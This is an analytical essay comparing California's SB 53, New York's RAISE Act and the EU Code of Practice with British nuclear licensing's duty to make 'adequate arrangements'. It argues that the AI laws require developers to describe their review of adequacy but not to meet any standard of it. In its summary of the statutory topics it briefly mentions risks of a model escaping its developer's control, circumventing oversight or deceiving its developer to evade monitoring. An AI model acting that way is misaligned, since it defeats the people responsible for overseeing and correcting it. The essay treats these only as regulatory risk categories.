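# Laws that make frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks, compared with nuclear site licensing

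## Goal-setting rules and frontier safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted an instrument that addresses the gravest risks from these models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under all three, the developer writes its own account of how it will assess and reduce those risks, and the authorities then hold it to that account.

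British nuclear regulation rests on a duty that looks much the same. A company that runs a nuclear site must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for staff training, emergencies and many other matters, and it designs those arrangements itself. Whether the AI instruments require as much of a developer as a nuclear licence requires of a site operator depends in large part on the word "adequate". The kinds of rule that a safety law can contain help explain why.

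### Three ways to write a safety rule

A café that sells chicken sandwiches, for example, faces a risk because bacteria multiply quickly in cooked chicken left in a warm room. The law in England addresses this risk in three ways at once.

Prescriptive regulation states the specific measures a company must take. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* (2013) make it an offence for the café to keep food of this sort above 8 °C, and require cooked food that is on sale hot to stay at 63 °C or more. The exceptions are also specific. For example, the owner has a defence if the sandwich had been on display for less than four hours and had been cold until then. An inspector can settle most cases within a minute by using a thermometer.

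Goal-setting regulation sets the safety result or standard that a company must reach and lets the company choose the method. Article 14 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), an EU regulation that Britain kept after it left the Union, forbids anyone to put unsafe food on the market. Food is unsafe if it is injurious to health or unfit for people to eat. The article does not specify how food must be refrigerated. Officials who have reason to suspect that food is unsafe may take it off the market even if it met every specific rule, including any on temperature.

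Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and run its own process for managing a risk. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004*, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a café to set up and maintain a procedure based on the principles of "hazard analysis and critical control points", or HACCP. The owner identifies the hazards, finds the steps where control is essential (cooking and chilling, for chicken) and sets a limit for each. The owner must also monitor those steps, decide in advance what to do when something goes wrong, check regularly that the measures work, and keep records.

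These kinds of rule are not sharply distinct. A limit of 8 °C could be called a very small goal, because it leaves the café free to choose its refrigerator. The Scottish judge Lord Cullen (1996) remarked in *The Development of Safety Legislation* that every legal requirement is prescriptive by nature, and that the useful question is what the detail is about. Some rules detail how an employer should identify hazards, assess risks and choose precautions, while others detail the precautions themselves. A management-based rule can therefore run to many pages and still let the company choose every precaution.

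Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) classifies the same rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Prescriptive rules ("technology-based" in the paper) govern what the firm does, goal-setting rules ("performance-based") govern the results, and management-based rules govern the planning. Under the paper's definition, a management-based rule does not itself require any particular result. But a planning duty often accompanies a separate standard for the result, as in the café example, so it is more useful to apply the term to planning duties with or without such a standard, and then ask which kind a given law contains.

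### A plan, and a plan that is good enough

Suppose the café owner writes a procedure that allows cooked chicken to stand at 20 °C all day, and the staff follow it. This would comply with a law that required only writing a procedure and following it. But it breaks the law in England, because the chicken is above 8 °C and the procedure fails Article 5, which requires limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable control of the hazard. The chicken may well also be unsafe under Article 14.

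A law of this kind can require a plan without requiring the plan to be good enough. Adding a duty to follow the plan does not fill this gap, since the owner who allows 20 °C and keeps to it is following the plan perfectly. A duty to follow a plan is easily mistaken for a requirement that the plan be good enough, because both give the authorities something to enforce.

Legislators who want plans to be adequate can pursue this in several ways. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat and poultry plants to have HACCP plans but, according to Coglianese and Lazer, does not approve them in advance. A plant can still be found in violation later if its plan falls short of the department's requirements or if it shipped contaminated meat. Other regulators read the plan before work starts and can refuse it. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash treat some such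 power as part of management-based regulation, in which government directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate.

Many laws require companies to gather and disclose information, and Coglianese and Lazer classify these laws by purpose. If legislators want to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and a company meets it by disclosing. If they want managers to behave differently because they have had to collect the facts, the law is an elementary form of management-based regulation. The distinction matters for SB 53, which has "transparency" in its title and also requires developers to follow the process they describe.

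### Why Britain moved to goal-setting

For more than a century, Britain made safety laws in response to individual disasters. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, Cullen recounts, new legislation required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. The rule was sensible and easy to check, but problems arose as such rules accumulated.

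By 1970 accidents at work were killing around 1,000 people a year in Britain and injuring half a million. The government appointed a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. He was an awkward choice because a tribunal had sharply criticised both him and the Board over the Aberfan disaster of 1966. The committee reported in July 1972. According to Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022), it found nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. Regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to adoption, and one had taken fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation, which suggests that full compliance would not have prevented most of them.

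The committee also thought that industry was changing too fast for rules of this kind, and called keeping them up to date "an endless and increasingly hopeless task". It proposed an Act that opened with a clear statement of general duties. Regulations under the Act would state objectives where practicable, and much of the remaining detail would move into codes of practice. Those who create the risks and those who work with them would bear the main responsibility. On the day of publication, the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the Commons that the aim was "a more self-regulating system" (Hansard, 1972).

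That phrase worried people at the time. The Trades Union Congress had told the committee that it did not accept the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and it had asked for more inspectors and higher fines. Some unions and Labour politicians, the historian Esbester writes, rejected the very idea that employers, workers and regulators had common interests, and wanted strong state regulation. Their fear was that a general duty would be a weak one. (The Congress still joined the employers' federation, the CBI, in pressing for early legislation.)

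The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 partly answered the fear. Section 2 obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends similar protection to the public. The phrase sets a demanding standard, which Cullen traces to a 1949 coal-mining case. Before any accident happens, the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused from acting only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove this. An employer can breach the duty even if no one is harmed. In 1993 a court held that the Science Museum in London had exposed the public to a risk because legionella bacteria might have escaped from its cooling tower.

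Section 2(3) of the Act also requires employers to prepare a written safety policy and revise it as often as is appropriate. The policy does not replace the general duty, so an employer with a well-written policy can still break section 2 by running a dangerous workplace. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of this law, describes the Act as setting out what employers must achieve, but not how.

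In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the principal offshore regulations should state objectives, with some detailed rules alongside. He saw merits in detailed rules, which let companies know what to expect and make breaches easier to detect and prosecute. But such rules go out of date, cannot cover every contingency and, most seriously in his view, can weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. In line with his recommendation, regulations made in 1995 require "appropriate measures" to protect people on an installation from fire and explosion. The requirement to fit emergency shutdown valves, which the government introduced after the disaster, stayed strict and specific.

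Cullen also recommended requiring offshore operators to produce a safety case, the set of documents in which a company justifies that its plant or operation is safe. Chemical plants on land had been preparing safety cases since 1984. The regulator did not formally accept those documents, though it could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. Cullen recommended formal acceptance for offshore operators, and under the 1992 regulations nobody may operate until the regulator has accepted the case. The case must show that the operator has identified all major hazards and reduced the risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. An operator that then departs from its own procedures can be prosecuted, an arrangement Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The offshore rules therefore require the operator to have a plan and someone other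 than the operator to judge whether it is good enough.

Robens and Cullen provide a narrower precedent than it may seem for letting AI developers write their own rules. They are natural authorities to cite because AI changes quickly and its developers know it better than any official does. But when British legislators took detail out of the law, they put a standard in its place, and for the worst hazards they also required permission. British law requires a licence for only a few activities. Nuclear power is one of them because, as Cullen put it, the hazard is so great that nothing else will do.

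### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. The two American laws call it a "frontier AI framework", and the EU Code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework". The risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control, any of which could kill many people or do enormous damage.

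Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so most frameworks say which protections must be in place if the model turns out to have a certain capability. This condition is called a *capability threshold*, and it describes an ability that would make the model dangerous without further safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to give real help to someone with only basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.

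Developers run *evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These include written questions, long practical tasks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials that compare how far novices get with and without the model. Tests can miss an ability that a more skilful user would find, so some developers act at an earlier warning level instead of waiting for a clear result. *Mitigations* are the protections. Some guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse, filtering its answers and watching for misuse.

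A *decision rule* connects these. For example, a new model might cross the threshold if novices in a trial complete most of the steps toward a dangerous pathogen with its help, but few without it. The framework lists the protections the developer needs before release and names the person or committee who decides whether they suffice. If they do not, the developer delays or restricts the release or, in some frameworks, stops training.

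The developer can decide for itself where the threshold lies, which tests count, what result is a pass and which protections are enough. A framework may therefore be long, technical and faithfully followed, and still set standards too low for safety.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first prominent framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if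 they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments were demanding as written, but they had no legal force, and each company judged for itself whether its mitigations were adequate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at legislation, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required protections before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and yearly audits by independent assessors. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their systems and others can check their safety claims independently, but they did not endorse a particular bill. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, kept the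 safety framework requirement but left out the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as turning voluntary commitments into duties with penalties, and says that much of it codifies what the large companies already claimed to do. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the law. The law thus took its central document, the safety framework, from the industry it regulates, which helps explain why developers still choose so much of the framework's content.

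New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer has had to comply with it.

Both state laws require a framework only from a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must address "catastrophic risk". Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

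The EU takes a different legal approach, combining binding duties with a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act places the duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the Code, and a company that signs it can show that it meets the Act by adhering to it, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

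| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding state law | State law, binding once in force | Voluntary code; one way of meeting binding duties in Article 55 of the AI Act |
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers; some reporting duties for smaller frontier developers | The same two groups, if they develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk that choose to sign |
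| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 (not yet in force) | Published 10 July 2025; the Article 55 duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services (reports); Attorney General (penalties) | New office in the Department of Financial Services (reports and rules); Attorney General (penalties) | European Commission, through its AI Office |

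## The nuclear licensee's duty to make and implement adequate arrangements

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a licence to use a site in Great Britain to install or operate a nuclear reactor or certain other installations, such as plants that make nuclear fuel. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, grants the licences and attaches conditions to them. Those conditions impose the duty to make and implement adequate arrangements.

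### One licensee, one site, 36 conditions

A licence names one company and one site. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the regulator's guide for applicants, the licence cannot be transferred, so a company that takes over a site needs a new one. A subsidiary can hold a licence only if it, and not its parent, is the "controlling mind" on the site.

The Act obliges the licensee to ensure that no event involving nuclear material on the site injures anyone or damages property. This duty concerns only the result, so it applies however good the licensee's procedures are. ONR's *LC 26* (2025) explains that the licensee cannot legally pass the duty to anyone else, so it must keep day-to-day control of the site even when contractors or tenants do the work.

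The conditions deal with how the licensee runs the site. The Act requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and ONR may vary or revoke them at any time. Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions, which cover training, emergencies, record-keeping, radioactive waste and dismantling the plant, among other matters. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives the full text. Eighteen of the 36 use the same words: the licensee "shall make and implement adequate arrangements" for the matter in question. Three more, on nuclear material on the site, quality management, and design changes to a plant under construction, use a close variant.

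The 2017 wording is still current. ONR's 2026 guide refers applicants to the handbook for the standard conditions, and its inspection guides from March and August 2026 repeat the handbook's wording of Conditions 28 and 23. The wording varies slightly at a few sites. For example, Scottish licences refer to different legislation on radioactive waste.

A company can prepare its arrangements in stages. When it applies for a licence, it needs fully developed arrangements for only eight conditions, including those on training, safety documentation and the organisation's capability. It needs others by the time ONR grants the licence, and the rest before it begins the activities they govern. ONR may also want to see a period of "shadow working", in which the company follows its arrangements as if it already held a licence. The company can then correct whatever fails, and ONR considers the company's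 performance when deciding whether to grant the licence.

### Make, implement, adequate

The duty has three parts, and a licensee can fail each of them separately. Condition 10, for example, requires adequate arrangements for training everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety. Suppose a site uses a crane to lift heavy containers of used fuel. If the licensee has no system for training its crane drivers, it has failed to *make* arrangements, even if every driver is skilled. If it has a good system with a yearly refresher course, but half the drivers have missed theirs, it has failed to *implement* the arrangements. If every driver attends every course, but no course covers what to do when a container jams in mid-air, the licensee has made and implemented arrangements, but they are not *adequate*.

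The café owner who allowed cooked chicken to stand at up to 20 °C, and kept to that limit, would pass the first two tests but fail the third.

ONR describes most of the conditions as goal-setting because they leave the content of the arrangements to the licensee. More precisely, the duty to make and implement adequate arrangements combines two kinds of regulation. The requirement to set up and run arrangements is management-based, while "adequate" adds a standard that the arrangements must meet. The condition also states their purpose. For example, arrangements under Condition 2 must prevent unauthorised people from entering the site, so if people regularly climb the fence, the licensee cannot defend it by showing that it was built according to plan.

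Inspectors need to look beyond the documents. In its guide to Condition 26, which concerns the supervision of work, ONR warns that a licensee may have a comprehensive set of documents, and that the greater test of adequacy lies in how it puts them into practice. Inspectors should therefore talk to the people who do the work as well as to their managers. (Condition 26 does not itself contain the adequate-arrangements sentence. It simply forbids operations that may affect safety unless suitable people control and supervise them. But ONR still expects a licensee to have procedures that ensure this.)

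A nuclear operator can have good documents but poor practice, as happened in 2020 at Heysham 1, a nuclear power station in Lancashire. The pressure vessel of a reactor there has hundreds of sealed openings that the operator, EDF Energy, must routinely inspect for defects. ONR's *Improvement Notice served at Heysham 1 Power Station* (2020) records that the regulator took formal action over shortfalls in these inspections on one reactor. But ONR judged that EDF had an adequate safety case for continuing to run the reactor, and that nobody had been at risk. EDF breached general regulations on pressure systems rather than a licence condition, but a licensee could fall short in the same way under Condition 28.

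### Condition 28: testing an emergency pump

Condition 28 requires adequate arrangements for the "regular and systematic examination, inspection, maintenance and testing" of all plant that may affect safety. For example, a power station might have an emergency pump to send cooling water to the reactor if the normal supply fails. The pump is normally idle, so only an inspection or a test would reveal a fault.

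The licensee must first have arrangements that set out who controls maintenance work and how the licensee decides what maintenance each item needs. In ONR's *LC 28*, the guide inspectors use for this condition, "plant" includes items that have no safety function themselves but whose failure could affect safety. For example, a water pipe that could burst and flood the pump room would count.

The arrangements must provide for a maintenance schedule for each plant. For the pump, the schedule might require a test run every month and a full overhaul every two years. The licensee chooses these intervals, since neither the licence nor the Act sets them. ONR expects the licensee to support each one with engineering evidence or operating experience, and to show that the work is enough to keep the pump as reliable as the safety case assumes.

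The condition is more specific about how the test is done. Suitably qualified and experienced people must carry it out, following a written scheme and within the interval in the schedule. A qualified person appointed by the licensee for the purpose must control and supervise the work. ONR also expects the written procedure to state clearly what counts as a pass or a fail.

If the schedule requires a test every month and the licensee runs it after six weeks, it has broken the condition, even if the pump works perfectly. The licensee's own figure has become binding. Nor can the licensee simply change the figure when it becomes inconvenient. ONR treats a new interval as a modification to the plant, so the licensee must justify the change on safety grounds, in more detail the more the item matters. (ONR can also agree to extend an interval.)

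If the test takes place on time but the pump delivers too little water, the supervisor must tell the licensee immediately. The licensee must then take "appropriate action" and ensure that the problem is recorded, investigated and reported under its arrangements for incidents. The condition does not specify the action, because it depends on the fault and on what other cooling is available. The licensee might repair the pump, bring a spare into service or shut the reactor down.

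Every test, whatever the result, requires a full and accurate report, dated and signed by the supervisor. Condition 6 requires the licensee to keep these records for 30 years, unless ONR approves a different period. After a pump is repaired, ONR expects an appropriate person to test and accept it before the station relies on it again.

The people, the written scheme, the interval and the signature are all easy to check, but a licensee could meet these requirements with a poor schedule. If it tested the pump only once every ten years, but did so on time with qualified staff and signed reports, it would satisfy the detailed paragraphs of Condition 28 and still breach the first, which requires adequate arrangements.

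ONR inspects this work. ONR's *Heysham 1* (2026) reports that in October 2025 inspectors checked how the station was carrying out its plans for a maintenance shutdown of its second reactor. They focused on structural integrity, and their findings helped ONR decide whether the reactor could restart.

### Conditions 14 and 23: the safety case and the operating rules

The maintenance schedule depends on the safety case, which establishes what the pump must do and how reliably. Condition 14, one of two conditions that govern the safety case, requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every phase of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. For example, a company can hold a licence before writing the safety report for construction, but it needs that report before it pours the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety.

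Condition 23 directly requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify the "conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". The licence calls these conditions and limits *operating rules*, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. *LC23*, ONR's August 2026 inspection guide, points out that Condition 23 does not use the usual sentence about arrangements. Here "adequate" describes the safety case itself, so a sound process for writing safety cases is not enough if the resulting safety case is inadequate.

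The guide gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. The safe amount depends on factors including the material's composition, its arrangement and what surrounds it. An operator could not work all this out during a shift, so the licensee does the analysis in advance, in the safety case, and turns it into a rule that anyone can check, such as a limit of one container of a certain type in the glovebox at any time. A separate operating instruction sets out how staff should move containers in and out.

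ONR expects operating rules to be clear, simple and measurable. They should avoid words such as "approximately", and their limits should allow for instrument error. If a tank must stay below 100 °C and the thermometer can be wrong by 3 °C, a rule that permits a reading of 99 °C could let staff comply while the true temperature is 102 °C. The limits for normal running should also be well below the point at which automatic protection starts, to leave time for an alarm to sound and staff to act.

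Inspectors also check whether the rules cover every permitted way of running the plant, every source of hazard and every fault sequence the licensee has identified, including cases where safety depends on having enough trained staff on duty.

Most importantly, each rule should follow from the safety case. ONR calls this link a "golden thread", which should run from the analysis of the hazard to the instructions that operators use. Inspectors scrutinise rules that rest only on a management decision, because these may indicate a weak safety case. They also challenge rules that serve commercial targets instead of safety. ONR expects the licensee to treat a change to a rule much like a change to the plant itself, and to justify it with a safety case.

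Operating rules are the closest nuclear match to a frontier safety framework. In both cases, the company writes down its operating limits and the protections it needs, and then has to keep to them. A capability threshold is similar to the limit on containers, since it marks the point beyond which existing protections may no longer be enough.

But Condition 23 also requires the limits to be those necessary for safety, supported by an adequate safety case. A licensee that allowed ten containers in the glovebox because ten suited the production schedule would break the condition even if it never exceeded ten. A law that required a developer only to write down its thresholds and respect them would lack Condition 23's requirement to justify the limits on safety grounds.

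### How ONR judges what is adequate

Condition 1 defines many of the terms in the licence, including "safety case", "operations" and "modification", but not "adequate". The meaning of "adequate" comes mainly from a legal test, established practice and ONR's guidance.

The legal test is whether the licensee has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which the nuclear industry shortens to ALARP. The Health and Safety at Work Act, which also applies on nuclear sites, uses the same test. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* says a licensee has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. The licensee can justify not doing more only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

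Suppose a second emergency pump would cost £1.2 million, and the harm it would prevent, weighted by its probability, is worth £1 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the licensee would probably still have to install it under the legal test, because a cost only slightly greater than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. In practice, ONR relies mainly on reasoned argument and uses figures like these as support. It does not consider whether a company can afford the measure, so a small or struggling licensee has to meet the same standard as a rich one.

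The test applies differently across the conditions. Conditions 32 and 34, on accumulating radioactive waste and preventing leaks, contain the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Most of the others do not, and ONR states that its ALARP guide does not apply to duties without those words. However, ONR expects an adequate safety case under Condition 23 to demonstrate that risks are ALARP. The test therefore applies to most of the important decisions about a plant through the safety case, even where the condition on a particular activity mentions only adequate arrangements.

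A licensee rarely needs to work everything out from scratch, because it can usually follow *relevant good practice*, the standards and methods that a regulator recognises as meeting the law in a given situation. For example, if similar power stations test their emergency pumps every month, and experience shows that this catches faults in time, a licensee that does the same has usually done enough. The British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes following relevant good practice as the normal way of meeting the ALARP duty. ONR notes that it can also help interpret words such as "adequate" and "suitable and sufficient".

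"Good" here means good enough, not the best in the world. "Relevant" means that the practice suits the circumstances, so a method from a large power station may be wrong for a small research reactor. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight because they have a special legal status. Published guidance from regulators comes next, followed by documents from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then well-established but unwritten practices.

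Relevant good practice is not itself a legal requirement. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that ONR repeated this in a new policy. A licensee may choose another method, but ONR may want evidence that the alternative reduces the risk just as well. Good practice also changes as people learn more about a hazard, and ONR expects operators of older plants to compare their protections with modern standards. For new or unusual hazards, good practice is only a starting point, and the licensee must make a more detailed argument.

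ONR's Safety Assessment Principles guide the inspectors who assess safety cases. They set out what ONR expects a good case to show and include numerical targets for risk. ONR checked them against international standards and regards them as relevant good practice. The current edition dates from 2014 and was revised in 2020. ONR consulted on a new version between July and September 2026 and expected to publish it in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

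Inspectors have technical inspection guides for individual licence conditions, such as Conditions 23, 26 and 28. The guide to Condition 28 lists 22 topics that an inspector might examine, including whether the licensee has enough qualified staff, whether overdue maintenance is building up, whether the test equipment gives accurate readings and whether the spare parts might be counterfeit. An inspector does not have to examine them all and should choose according to risk. The guides are for inspectors, but ONR's *Technical inspection guides (TIGs)* acknowledges that they also show licensees what the regulator expects of their arrangements.

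"Adequate" is therefore much less vague than it looks. An operator can read in advance the principles and guides ONR will use to judge its work, and can look at what similar sites do. If a case reaches court, ONR's view of good practice is likely to be persuasive, but the court decides whether the licensee did what was reasonably practicable.

Under this approach, however, a licensee that is unsure how much is enough may produce more analysis than the risk warrants, and legally optional guidance may come to feel compulsory. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group commissioned by the Prime Minister, reported in November 2025 that regulation had become more laborious than the risks warranted. It found that safety cases had grown longer and more complex and that "a tendency towards caution had taken hold", according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).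 Its 47 recommendations covered the test of gross disproportion, among other subjects, according to Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025).

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. By the end of September, Wangmo reports, the Centre for British Progress could find significant progress on only 10. Regulators and the industry have also agreed some working principles. According to ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), they accept that there may be several valid ways to show that risks are ALARP, and encourage the use of good practice and earlier decisions to avoid unnecessary analysis from first principles. The criticism is mainly about how much work it takes to show that a plant is safe enough, and the reforms leave the duty to show this with the licensee.

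### Conditions that are not goal-setting

Some conditions leave the licensee little or no choice of method. Condition 13, for example, requires a nuclear safety committee to advise the licensee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting, and the licensee must send ONR a full record of the meeting within 14 days.

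Condition 5 similarly specifies exactly what the licensee must record about nuclear material that leaves the site: its type, form and quantity, how it was packed, where it went and when. The licensee must normally keep the record for 30 years, or for 50 if the material is lost on the way or stolen.

Other conditions are short and absolute but still require judgement. Condition 27 forbids the licensee to operate, inspect or maintain a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order. The licensee has to work out which mechanisms are sufficient, normally through the safety case, but it breaches the condition if they are not connected, even if it had a good plan for connecting them.

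The licence therefore mixes all three kinds of regulation, as the food hygiene rules do. The prescriptive rules in Condition 13 make sense because the committee exists partly to question the licensee's judgement. If the licensee could decide how many independent members were adequate, it might decide it needed none.

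## The framework duty in California and New York

The central duty in SB 53 is in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Section 1421 of New York's RAISE Act uses the same four verbs and almost the same list of topics. Its wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill introduced in January 2026 to replace the first version of the Act.

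The duties to write, implement and comply with a framework cover much of what a nuclear licensee must do to make and implement its arrangements. Suppose a framework promises that a panel of biologists will test every new model before release. The developer implements this by recruiting the panel and giving it access to the models, and complies by holding back any model the panel has not yet tested. The developer must also publish its framework, whereas the nuclear conditions on training, maintenance and safety cases do not require a licensee to put its arrangements on a website.

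### The ten topics

Four of the topics cover the steps in a decision about a single model. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for identifying whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. It must also describe how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company. Internal use is also a separate topic, which includes the risk that a model circumvents its oversight mechanisms. Some of the danger can arise before release, because a company may use a model to write its software for months before any customer sees it.

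Two other topics are how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether its mitigations work.

Two more requirements concern security. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by outsiders or its own staff. The developer does not have to describe protections for weights it has published. The framework must also explain how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", which include a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

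Under the remaining topics, the developer describes when and why it updates the framework, how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework's processes.

The ten topics are sensible ones for a document about catastrophic risk, and a developer that dealt seriously with all of them would have considered most of what matters. But none of them requires the developer to state how much risk it is willing to accept. A capability threshold does not determine whether the risk that remains after mitigation is tolerable, and on that question the developer only has to describe its review.

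### Describing an approach

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so the section imposes a duty to write about the topics but not any separate duty for each topic.

Section 22757.12(a) requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but does not require it to use any. A company could describe its approach by writing that it invites outside experts to test for biological risks, tests for cyber risks with its own staff, and may change this practice at any time. It could perhaps even write that it uses no third parties, although the Attorney General might argue that a company cannot describe how it approaches something it never does.

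A Californian developer must also describe how it incorporates standards, but the section does not make any particular standard binding or require the developer to justify leaving one out. ONR, by contrast, may require a licensee to justify departing from relevant good practice.

The word "adequacy" occurs once in each law, in the topic on reviewing mitigations before deployment. A frontier developer must describe how it reviews adequacy, whereas a nuclear licensee's arrangements must be adequate, and ONR or a court can find that they are not. The developer need not reach any particular conclusion in its review. Neither law forbids it from deploying a model after finding the mitigations inadequate, unless the developer has put such a rule into its framework.

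A developer could set its threshold for biological risk so high that a model reaches it only by guiding a complete novice, without a single error, through every step of making and releasing a pathogen. Staff could test for this with a fifty-question quiz. If a model passes the quiz, the mitigation could be a line in the terms of service that forbids misuse, and the chief executive could review whether that line is adequate before release. Like the café's 20 °C limit for cooked chicken, this framework would offer little protection even if the company followed it to the letter. Yet it describes a threshold, an assessment, a mitigation and a review, and with a few similar paragraphs on the other topics it would cover the whole list.

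### Whether "compliant document" sets a minimum

The Attorney General's best textual argument against such a framework is in the penalty clauses. Both laws make a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish a "compliant document". A blank page titled "Frontier AI Framework" would surely not qualify, so the phrase must set some minimum.

The definition of a framework gives the minimum some substance. Both laws define it as a set of written "technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a statement of values does not qualify. The Attorney General could go further and argue that a line in the terms of service is not really a protocol to mitigate the risk of a biological weapon. Two other provisions support that argument in California. The Act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its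 findings state that not all developers already provide reporting "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's bill contains the same complaint about insufficient information but no instruction on liberal construction.

Other parts of SB 53, however, suggest that the California Legislature did not intend to set a test of quality for the framework, because it wrote such tests expressly elsewhere. A large developer must give employees a "reasonable" internal process for raising concerns anonymously. If it sends the state its summaries of internal-use risk on a schedule other than every three months, that schedule must be "reasonable". The Act also prohibits misleading statements unless the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". It attaches no such adjective to the framework, its thresholds or its mitigations. The section that requires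 the framework also says that, in the reports accompanying new models, disclosures matching or exceeding industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required".

The definition does not set a minimum level of effectiveness either, because "to mitigate" states only a protocol's purpose. A measure that cuts a risk by one per cent still mitigates it. A court could therefore read "compliant document" to require a complete and genuine framework, with real protocols on every topic. It would have to stretch the phrase to require that the protocols also be good enough, and the statute has no standard for what is "enough".

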